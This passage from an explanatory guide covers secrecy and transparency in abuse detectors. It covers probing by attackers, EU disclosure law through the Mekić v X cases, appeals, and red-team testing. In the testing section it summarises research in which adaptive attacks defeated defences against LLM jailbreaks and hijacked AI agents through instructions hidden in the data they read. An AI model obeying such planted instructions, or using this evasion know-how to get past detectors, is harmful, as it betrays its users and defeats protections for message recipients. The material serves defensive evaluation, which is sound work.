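An attacker can also learn what the system counts as similar by noting which probe led to an account's closure. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculate that each closed account can reveal about 5.6 bits of information. If the system closes accounts only when their number of probes reaches a power of two, such as 64 or 128, each closure reveals at most 4.4 bits. But the delay gives attackers extra probes, so they might need only half as many accounts.

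By watching a prober for longer, the operator can find other accounts the attacker controls. Rejecting the recognised probes in the meantime is safest, since otherwise the attacker keeps learning. On the invented service, watching for longer suits payment fraud better than advertising, because the operator can look for requests that name the same receiving bank account, whoever sends them.

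## Explaining decisions to honest users and meeting legal duties

A service that silently watches or rejects suspected probers also does this to honest people its detector mistakes for probers. People who don't know that the service blocked their message can't correct it, appeal, or avoid the problem next time. The operator may not discover the mistake either, because nobody complains.

### What secrecy costs people who are wrongly flagged

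Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, posted on X in October 2023 about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's detector reacted to words in the post and restricted his account, which disappeared from search results. X did not tell him, and he found out only when other users said they couldn't find him. According to a data-protection judgment by the Amsterdam District Court (2024), a further review found the restriction unjustified and X lifted it five days after the post, but again didn't tell him. In January 2024, after he had gone to court, he learned which post had caused the restriction.

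Others could at least see the restriction on Mekić's account. Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that anyone can test whether an account appears in search, but it is much harder to prove that a service has quietly ranked someone's posts lower.

Randomised verdicts add to the number of people affected. If randomising raises the invented service's false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the service flags 990 more honest messages a day, 5,940 instead of 4,950. Randomising also means that identical messages can be treated differently. Two neighbours might send the same invitation to a street party, and the detector might block only one. The blocked neighbour has no mistake to correct, and the only accurate explanation is that chance decided the outcome.

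### When people adapt to a rule they can't see

Research on *strategic classification* studies people who spend effort or money changing their features to get a favourable decision. Most of it assumes that people know the decision rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study what happens when an organisation hides the rule and people have to estimate it, for example from decisions about their friends.

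Let f be the real classifier and f̂ people's estimate of it. Let h(x) be the correct decision about person x, and Δ(x, f̂) the person's features after adapting to the estimate. The error rate is

err(f, f̂) = probability that h(x) ≠ f(Δ(x, f̂))

The *price of opacity* is the difference between the error rates with a hidden rule and a published one:

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

If the price is positive, hiding the rule causes more errors. In the model, acceptance is worth 1 and refusal −1, so a refused person will make any change that costs less than 2 if it seems certain to bring acceptance.

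Suppose 1,000 people apply to the invented service for permission to send bulk messages. The service scores how established each account is, and the scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100. The 600 applicants above 40 are honest and the other 400 are abusive. Each extra point costs an applicant 0.1, and applicants will add at most 20 points. The operator therefore sets the limit at 60, which honest applicants can reach and abusive ones can't.

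| Limit applicants believe in | What they do | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (published) | Those between 40 and 60 raise their scores to 60 | 0 |
| 58 | Those between 38 and 58 stop at 58, and those between 58 and 60 do nothing | 200 |
| 62 | Those between 42 and 62 raise their scores to 62, and those between 40 and 42 give up | 20 |

The price of opacity is 20 percentage points if applicants guess that the limit is 58, and 2 if they guess 62. A guess of 58 is wrong about only the 20 applicants who start between 58 and the real limit of 60, but it leads another 180 honest applicants to stop just short of that limit. Ghalme and colleagues call everyone whose result changes because of a wrong guess the *enlargement set*, and prove that all of them would have been accepted if the rule had been published.

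Hiding the rule therefore raises the error rate by the share of applicants who are honest members of this set, minus the share who are abusive members. The published rule would have misclassified every abusive member, so their share can't exceed that rule's error rate. Hiding the rule is therefore certain to increase errors if the set's share of applicants is more than twice the published rule's error rate.

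Hiding the limit can also help. Suppose the operator had set the limit at 45 without allowing for adaptation. If it published this limit, everyone above 25 could get in, including 150 abusive applicants. If it hid the limit and everyone guessed 43, it would refuse all the abusive applicants and only 50 honest ones, so the price of opacity would be −10 percentage points.

Hiding a rule is therefore most likely to hurt the defender when most people near the limit are honest and could easily comply if they knew it. The invented service's limit of 300 strangers an hour may be such a rule. An honest organiser who knows the limit can send invitations more slowly, and a spammer can find it with ten probes even if the service hides it.

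In experiments on a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding the rule could add substantially to prediction error and disproportionately harm people with few social connections. On an abuse detector's shared channel, attackers with many accounts are better informed than honest users. However, the model assumes that the organisation designs its rule as if people knew it. An organisation that could predict people's guesses about the rule could allow for them in its design.

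### Disclosing part of a rule

An operator can also disclose only part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that organisations can make their decisions more accurate by revealing true but incomplete information. Partial disclosure can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same.

For example, suppose the limit is 45, and applicants initially believe it is equally likely to be 45, 52, 59, 66, 73, 80, 87 or 94. The service could truthfully tell them that it is one of the four lowest values.

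| What applicants know | Expected gain from reaching 45 | Who raises their score to 45 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact limit | 2 | Those above 25 | 150 abusive applicants accepted |
| It is one of four values | 0.5 | Those above 40 | None |
| It is one of eight values | 0.25 | Those above 42.5 | 25 honest applicants refused |

With less convenient numbers, some errors would remain. The advantage may also fade as people compare results. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) notes that if observations are enough to identify the classifier, people should eventually come close to knowing it fully. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes research on people who learn about a rule from their peers. That research focuses on the unfairness that results when some groups know more than others.

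### The duty to give reasons

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online services that carry users' content. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they restrict content or an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. These restrictions include removing or demoting content, suspending payments and closing accounts. The operator of a messaging or payment service must first check whether it is a hosting service.

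The statement must describe the restriction and, where relevant, its duration. It must also give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, cite the legal or contractual rule, and explain how to seek redress. The options can include an internal complaint, an out-of-court settlement body and the courts. Under Article 20, platforms that must run an internal complaints system can't rely on automation alone to decide complaints.

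The timing rule matters most for silent enforcement. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* gives the text of the rule, under which the duty to explain a restriction applies from the date of the restriction at the latest, if the service has the user's electronic contact details. A company that delays bans so it can issue them together restricts nobody until the bans begin, so the wording seems to allow the delay. Hiding someone's posts without telling them is a restriction from the first day, so the duty applies from then.

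Article 17 makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". This should cover the spammer with forty versions of an advertisement, but probably not a fraudster who sends one request to one victim, or a campaign of political abuse. The exception depends on what the content is, not on how the detector classified it, so on the wording, the sender of an honest newsletter mistaken for spam is still owed reasons. The operator can't tell in advance which of its spam verdicts are mistakes, so relying on the exception for all of them is risky.

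Mekić used Article 17 against X in a small-claims case. On 5 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) held that hiding his account from search counted as restricting visibility. X had sent an automatic acknowledgement, a general description of its systems and, three months after the restriction, a letter that left out his routes to redress. The court found that none of these met the requirements, and rejected X's argument that it handled too many posts to do better. It made no formal declaration that X had broken Article 17, because Mekić by then knew the reason for the restriction, but it ordered X to give him an effective point of contact. It also awarded him $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the period of the restriction. Leerssen describes this as the first award of damages under the DSA, but the court based it on breach of contract.

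### The right to an explanation and trade secrets

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people further rights over decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", express their view and contest the decision.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, explained the first of these rights in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment indicated that she couldn't pay. The court held that the credit company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough, and the company does not have to disclose its full algorithm.

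The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. That information is useful to honest people, but attackers send probes to get it too. If the invented service told a refused applicant that a score of 60 would have been enough, it would disclose the limit in one reply. An operator that randomised its verdicts might also have to disclose the randomisation, since chance would be part of the procedure it applied. This would tell an attacker little, because about three probes are enough to detect randomness.

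A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The EU Court of Justice also ruled out national laws that deny access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake.

The Amsterdam court's data-protection judgment of 4 July 2024 shows that these rights can apply to abuse detectors. X argued that its decision wasn't automated because people had set the detector's parameters. The court found that no person had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić. It considered the effect significant because he used the account professionally and because the suspicion concerned child abuse. The court said X should have told him about the restriction when it began. X also had to disclose the factors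 it had considered, along with labels, reputation scores and internal notes about his account, or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. But the court said he had no right to the algorithm itself.

X then offered Mekić some of the data if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he refused. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*, a later ruling upheld the penalties because X could have complied.

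In April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided which parts of the internal notes X could keep secret. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the judges read the full notes and considered each part separately. X had to disclose the labels from its spam filter, which were few and partly outdated, because it had not shown that doing so would create a concrete risk. It could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions. The judges accepted that these times could show bot operators how fast X's systems respond, and that giving Mekić the date was enough.

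The ruling is a useful precedent for defenders because it protects a particular signal after a specific explanation of the danger of disclosing it. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary van Bruggen (2026) told parliament that the ruling applied existing law to one case without reinterpreting it. She added that it shows companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

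The GDPR rules may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), they would make it easier to automate decisions about contracts and let companies refuse, delay or charge for access requests they consider abusive. The second change could help operators that suspect attackers of using access requests as probes, as well as those that want to avoid honest questions. The proposal was still under negotiation on 21 May 2026, the date of a compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), so operators would need to check the current text.

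### Openness and secrecy compared

The best argument for openness is that hiding a verdict can keep it from honest users more effectively than from attackers, who can often find it out anyway. A spammer can check whether messages reach a dummy account, while an honest organiser with one account may never learn that half the invitations disappeared.

The best argument for secrecy is that about two in three notices on the invented service would go to abusers, who could use them to improve their scams and harm the people who receive them. Techdirt, a technology blog, objects that Article 17 makes sites explain themselves to trolls and appears to outlaw hidden action against malicious users. In 2024, Leerssen agreed that explanations might help spammers and criminals, but considered the danger mostly theoretical while large platforms explained so little. He didn't measure how much a notice helps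 an attacker.

The first argument is strongest for the fact of a restriction, which attackers can usually discover, and the second for details that would take them many probes to find. An operator can therefore usually disclose the restriction and the rule behind it while keeping the detector's features secret. Cases where staying silent protects people, such as an active phishing campaign, are hard because the DSA has no general exception for them.

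### Naming the rule but not the features

A notice can meet the main requirements of Article 17 without describing the detector. For an advertisement on the invented service, the operator might divide the information as follows:

| Subject | What the notice says | What the operator keeps secret |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "We blocked this message" | Any delay or extra checks before the block |
| Rule | "Our terms prohibit bulk advertising" | The words or other features that mattered most |
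| Facts | Which message it was and the date | The score, the threshold and the exact time |
| Automation | "An automated system made this decision" | The type of model and its training data |
| Redress | How to ask for a review and where else to complain | Reviewers' names |

The notice must still be specific enough for the sender to contest it. "You broke our rules" is too vague, because the sender couldn't tell whether to argue that the message wasn't advertising or that the recipients had asked for it. If the sender also has a GDPR right to an explanation, the operator may have to say more about the factors it used. The easiest factors to explain are those that still help detect abuse after they are disclosed, such as the number of messages to strangers.

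### A challenge that real users can pass

A service can also let flagged people show that they are genuine. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues described Facebook's approach in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (2020). Facebook blocks suspected fake accounts but restores access to owners who pass a challenge, such as confirming a phone number or solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The researchers note that on a network with billions of users, even a detector that was right about 99% of the accounts it flagged would wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people a day.

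Suppose that 90% of honest senders and 10% of abusive senders on the invented service pass a challenge. Each day, 4,455 of the 4,950 wrongly blocked messages would then go through, but so would 950 abusive ones. If attackers raised their pass rate to 30%, 2,850 abusive messages would go through.

Some attackers got past Facebook's challenges. In August 2018, reviewers labelled tens of thousands of accounts that had passed. Of those that Facebook's existing bot rules had not caught, about 41% were abusive. This figure covers only accounts that passed, so it doesn't measure how many attackers the challenges stopped or how many real people gave up.

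Facebook tests new challenges on some flagged accounts and later checks whether those that passed behave like real users. After a launch, it also keeps a small group on the old version, which helped it discover three cases of attackers adapting. The model used to assess these accounts doesn't trigger any action against them, so attackers have no direct way to learn which signals it uses.

Kozlov and colleagues suggest making challenges harder when the detector is more confident that an account is fake. This spares many honest people the hardest challenges, but it also lets an attacker infer the score from the challenge that appears. The operator could instead base the difficulty on what the account is trying to do, such as making a payment or writing to many strangers. Some honest people have no phone or can't solve a visual puzzle, so a challenge should not be the only way to regain access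 to an account.

### Appeals to a person

Appeals catch mistakes that a challenge can't, because owning a real phone doesn't prove that a user is honest, and an honest user can write something that looks like fraud. The reviewer needs the power to overturn the detector's decision. In Mekić's case, the Amsterdam District Court said that a review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer has authority to change the decision and considers all the relevant information.

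Reviewing appeals can be manageable. If the senders of 10% of wrongly blocked messages and 2% of abusive ones appealed, the invented service would receive 685 appeals a day. At five minutes each, these would take about 57 hours to review, enough to occupy roughly seven reviewers for an eight-hour day. Clearer notices would probably bring more appeals, so the operator should plan for a higher number.

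Attackers can use appeals as probes too. A spammer could appeal against several versions of an advertisement and compare the replies. The operator can limit what this reveals in a few ways:

- Reviewers can see the detector's signals, but their replies name only the rule and the result.
- Accounts that the service has good reason to link share an allowance for fast reviews. Further appeals wait longer, but the service still considers them.
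- A successful appeal releases that message without exempting the account or the wording from future checks. Otherwise a spammer could win one appeal and send 10,000 copies.
- The operator checks successful appeals before adding them to the training data, because attackers could use false appeals to teach the detector that abuse is legitimate.

The third measure can be unfair to an honest sender whose weekly newsletter the detector blocks every time. After a second successful appeal, a reviewer could approve that newsletter for its existing subscribers and limit how many new people it may reach.

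## Measuring how much protection the secrecy gives

Secrecy makes notices less useful to honest people, and randomising verdicts adds errors. An operator can measure how much protection these measures give in return by paying testers to attack the detector with different amounts of inside knowledge. If learning the secrets barely reduces what testers must spend to succeed, the secrets protect very little.

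### Three levels of knowledge

- *Outsider:* has ordinary accounts and whatever is public.
- *Outsider with the feature list:* also knows which features the detector uses, but not how much each counts.
- *Insider:* knows the features, weights, thresholds, training examples and defences, but not the keys that the operator can replace at once, such as the secret seed for random verdicts.

These levels roughly match what NIST calls black-box, grey-box and white-box attacks. Real attackers may be closer to the middle level than to the lowest, because they can often guess the features.

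A test might go as follows:

1. Choose goals that matter to real attackers, such as getting a payment request to one particular inbox or delivering 1,000 advertisements. Test targeted and indiscriminate attacks separately.
2. Use a different team at each level, with similar skills, because people who have seen the feature list can't forget it.
3. Have the teams buy accounts at the price attackers pay, send messages only to test inboxes, and keep the results out of the training data.
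4. Count a success only if the abuse would work. A message that arrives with its link broken is a failure.
5. Record the probes, accounts, days and money each team uses, and separate the cost of finding an evasion from the cost of using it.
6. Measure errors on honest messages over the same period, since a detector can look secure by flagging nearly everything.

### What a success costs and what it earns

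Suppose three teams test the invented service, and each gets 1,000 advertisements delivered. Their only costs are accounts, at $2 each, and working time, at the wages attackers would pay.

| Level | Probes | Accounts | Days | Cost of finding an evasion | Cost of using it | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 2,900 | 180 | 10 | $330 | $70 | $0.40 |
| Outsider with the feature list | 200 | 45 | 2 | $30 | $70 | $0.10 |
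| Insider | 60 | 38 | 1 | $10 | $70 | $0.08 |

Hiding the feature list adds $0.30 to an attacker's cost per success. Once attackers have the list, hiding everything else adds only $0.02, so the operator should be more concerned about access to the list than access to the weights.

Whether this matters depends on what a success earns the attacker:

| Earnings per success | Outsider's profit | Profit with the feature list | Insider's profit |
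|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | −$0.35 | −$0.05 | −$0.03 |
| $0.20 | −$0.20 | $0.10 | $0.12 |
| $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.42 |

At $0.05, spam is unprofitable even after a leak, so the operator could publish the feature list. At $0.20, spam is unprofitable only while the features stay secret, so the operator needs a plan for a leak. At $0.50, spammers already make money, and secrecy only reduces their profit.

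These results also depend on how long an evasion keeps working. If each team could use its evasion 10,000 times before the detector changed, the outsider's cost would fall to about $0.10 per success and the insider's to $0.07. Hiding the feature list would then add only $0.03 to the cost of each success, and a spammer who earned $0.20 per success would profit without any leak. Secrecy gives the most protection when the operator retrains the detector often enough that attackers have to keep repeating the search.

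The operator can also estimate what a leak would cost the service. Suppose a leak lets through another 2,500 abusive messages a day, each message does $0.50 of harm, and replacing the features takes ten days. Each leak then costs $12,500. If there are two leaks a year, the service would save $12,500 a year either by preventing one of them or by preparing replacement features in advance so that recovery takes five days instead of ten.

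### Defences that only obstruct the attack algorithm

A failed attack may show only that the testers used the wrong method. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the score fastest. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless. Some included a step that has no gradient, and others added randomness, so that each calculation gave a different direction. The standard algorithms failed to find evasions that still existed.

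Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on obscuring the gradient, and partly defeated the seventh. When a defence changed the image randomly, they averaged the gradient over many draws. When a defence included a step that had no gradient but barely changed the image, they calculated the gradient as if that step did nothing. The two defences that didn't rely on obscuring the gradient still classified 47% and 15% of images correctly under attack.

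Attackers on a messaging service rarely have gradients to follow, but testers can make the same mistake. A program that changes one word at a time and believes every verdict will fail against a randomised detector, while one that repeats each probe may succeed. Several of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list apply to abuse detectors with little change:

- Insiders do worse than outsiders. This should not happen, because an insider can always ignore the extra information.
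- Random guessing finds evasions that a careful search misses.
- Allowing testers to change more of the message doesn't help them.
- Testers fail even when they may change everything. At that point they could send an ordinary honest message, which should nearly always pass.

Any of these suggests that the attack needs more work before the operator can trust the result. If the detector has a fixed version, Lucas and colleagues suggest also searching a region near the original input by brute force to see whether the attack missed anything.

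### Testers who adapt to the defence

Testers should know what the defence is and design their attacks to defeat it. NIST recommends testing against strong adaptive attacks like these and says that people who propose a defence should also try to break it, but many still don't. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into harmful behaviour. Most of the defences had a reported attack success rate near zero, but adapted attacks beat most of them over 90% of the time. In one test, only about 1% of a fixed set of attacks got past two of the defences, while a search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

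Tailoring made a similar difference in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a centre within NIST. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to hijack an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, by hiding instructions in the data it read. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the best new one worked 81% of the time. The researchers developed the new attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the increase wasn't just from fitting the attacks to particular tasks. Testers of an abuse detector can likewise develop an evasion on one set of messages and measure it on another.

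Adapted attacks can be simple. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages for which the detector's result was uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it, mostly by simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. A team that tests only with advanced algorithms could miss the easiest attack.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers often assume attackers have knowledge and access that real attackers would struggle to get. One published attack they discuss targets a hospital system for detecting staff who open patients' records without good reason. Even in the version where the attacker has only partial knowledge, the attacker is assumed to see about 24,700 record requests from one week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working every day would see about 140.

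Judging a defence only by how it performs against insiders misses most of what secrecy does, which is to make attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. In a three-level test, the outsider's effort estimates how hard an attack is now, and the insider's estimates how hard it would be after a serious leak.

Some recent tests fall between these levels. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the defence's rules and inputs but not the model's weights, and can probe for up to ten rounds. It can't reuse what it learned from one page on the next. A test of an abuse detector should let the attacking teams carry over what they learn, because spammers can. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*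 (2026) proposes testing against an attacker who knows the policy, and also measuring how much useful work the defended system still does.

### Too few tries

Testing each attack only once makes a randomised detector look better than it is, because a real attacker can resend a blocked message. When CAISI attempted each of five hijacking tasks 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The operator should report an attacker's chance of success after 1, 5 and 20 tries, and the cost of making them.

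A short run of failures also proves little. If testers make n independent attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 failures, it could still be 3%, which on the invented service would be 300 of the 10,000 abusive messages sent each day.

The cheapest success can matter more than the average, so the operator should look at both. Suppose five testers at the same level spend $900, $700, $650, $600 and $150 to find an evasion. The average is $600, but the tester who spent $150 could sell the method to the others. The operator should also use enough testers to have a reasonable chance of finding the cheapest evasion.

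Even a large team can miss weaknesses, and NIST warns that tests may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 AI models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successes differed sharply between models. Few operators could run a test of that size, so they also need evidence from real attacks.

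### Comparison groups in live traffic

Acting against suspected abuse removes some of the evidence about whether the action was right. If a payment company blocks a payment, it never finds out whether the customer would have reported fraud. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how the payment company Stripe dealt with this by adding randomness to its decisions. More generally, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens explain in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that acting on a model's predictions can bias later tests of them, and that testing on a randomly chosen group where nobody acts on the predictions avoids this bias.

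Facebook built such groups into its system in 2011. According to Stein and colleagues, a rule could apply its response to most of the affected users and withhold it from a smaller group. Analysts could then check, for instance, how often people rejected the friend requests that the detector had classified as unwanted.

If the invented service delivered a random 1% of the messages it flagged, about 145 a day would go through, around 95 of them abusive and 50 honest. After a month, the operator could estimate the share of honest messages among those it flags to within about 1.5 percentage points, but people would have received about 2,850 abusive messages. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) warns that control groups let bad activity into financial systems and that regulation sometimes prohibits them. The alternative it mentions, having people label cases by hand, is expensive and unreliable for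 fraud.

The operator should leave the most dangerous messages out of the experiment. It should also choose the group by recipient or with a secret key, or a spammer could resend a message until one copy landed in the group.

The operator can measure what the secret features contribute without deliberately letting any abuse through. It can calculate two verdicts for every message, one with the secret features and one without, and act only on the first. The secret features' contribution on a given day is the number of abusive messages that only the first verdict catches.

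### When abuse reports fall

A fall in abuse reports doesn't necessarily mean there is less abuse. Reports may also fall because messages now go to a spam folder that nobody reads, or because attackers have moved to people who don't know how to report abuse. The detector's count of flagged messages is also ambiguous, since it falls both when spammers give up and when they learn to evade detection.

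Reviewing a random sample of delivered messages avoids this problem, but the sample has to be large. On the invented service, about 500 of the 985,550 messages delivered each day are abusive, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about five. If attackers doubled the amount getting through, the next sample would contain about ten, but a count that high would occur by chance about 3% of the time even if nothing had changed. Sampling more heavily from messages with high scores finds more abuse for the same work, but the operator has to correct for this when estimating the total. The operator should still sample some low-scoring messages, because a successful evasion may score very low. Reading private messages intrudes on honest people, so a service may have to rely on volunteers and test inboxes.

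### How long a change lasts

The operator can measure how quickly attackers adapt by recording the date of each detector change and tracking the abuse that the change was meant to stop. One useful measure is the number of days until half of the initial reduction in abuse has disappeared.

An estimate of how long hidden features last should include those that still work. Suppose attackers got round three hidden features after 20, 35 and 60 days, and two others still work after 90. The three failures average 38 days, but the median of all five is 60. If similar features that attackers already knew about had a median life of 10 days, secrecy may have added about 50 days. The comparison is only fair if the hidden features weren't also harder for attackers to change.

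### Signs that a secret has leaked

A leak should change how attackers behave before they succeed. Outsiders normally get many probes flagged while they search. If new accounts start getting abuse through on the first or second try, their owners may have learned the answer somewhere else. Other signs include:

- Unrelated groups of spammers drop the same habit in the same week, such as the odd line break that gave one spam program away.
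- Abusive accounts cluster just below a secret limit.
- Abuse changes on a secret feature but stays the same on features that are equally easy to change.
- Spammers start avoiding a decoy, which is a false feature that the operator put in an internal document. Since the decoy never affects a verdict, probing can't explain this.

Each of these except the decoy can have an innocent explanation. The author of a spam program might fix the line break without knowing that anyone was looking for it.

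Features that the operator has held back can provide an automatic alarm. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, trained a hidden model on these features and tracked how often it disagreed with the live one. After each input, the system updates the disagreement rate d:

new d = (1 − 1/N) × old d + (1/N) × (1 if the models disagree, 0 if they agree)

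They set N to 500, so that recent inputs counted most. If d moved more than three standard deviations from its normal value, people labelled 500 inputs, and the system retrained both models if accuracy had fallen.

In simulated attacks on four datasets, this method detected every attack, and people had to label only 2.5% to 5% of the inputs. On phishing pages, average accuracy was 90% to 91%, compared with 69% if the operator did nothing and 94% if people labelled everything. An older alarm, which monitored inputs on which the live model was uncertain, missed all four attacks because the simulated attackers avoided such inputs.

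Half of the inputs in these simulations were abusive, compared with 1% on the invented service. Even if the two models began to disagree on every abusive message there, d would rise by at most one percentage point. The operator would need a much larger N to detect a change that small.

### When to replace features, keys or models

| What the operator finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A key has leaked, or someone who knew it has left | Replace the key at once |
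| The feature list has leaked, but abuse still costs more than it earns | Keep the features and repeat the test with current prices |
| The feature list has leaked, and abuse now pays | Bring in the replacement features and retrain |
| A secret feature has stopped catching abuse | Check whether it still slows attackers down, and replace it if it doesn't |
| A new evasion works, but the features still separate abuse from honest use | Retrain the model on examples of the evasion |
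| The live and hidden models disagree more, and labels confirm an attack | Retrain both, and keep the same features hidden if accuracy allows, because swapping them exposes them to probing |
| Insiders do worse than outsiders in a test | Improve the attack before changing the detector |
| Abuse reports fall and nothing else has changed | Review a random sample of delivered messages first |
| The detector has changed substantially, or the last test was six months ago | Repeat the three-level test |
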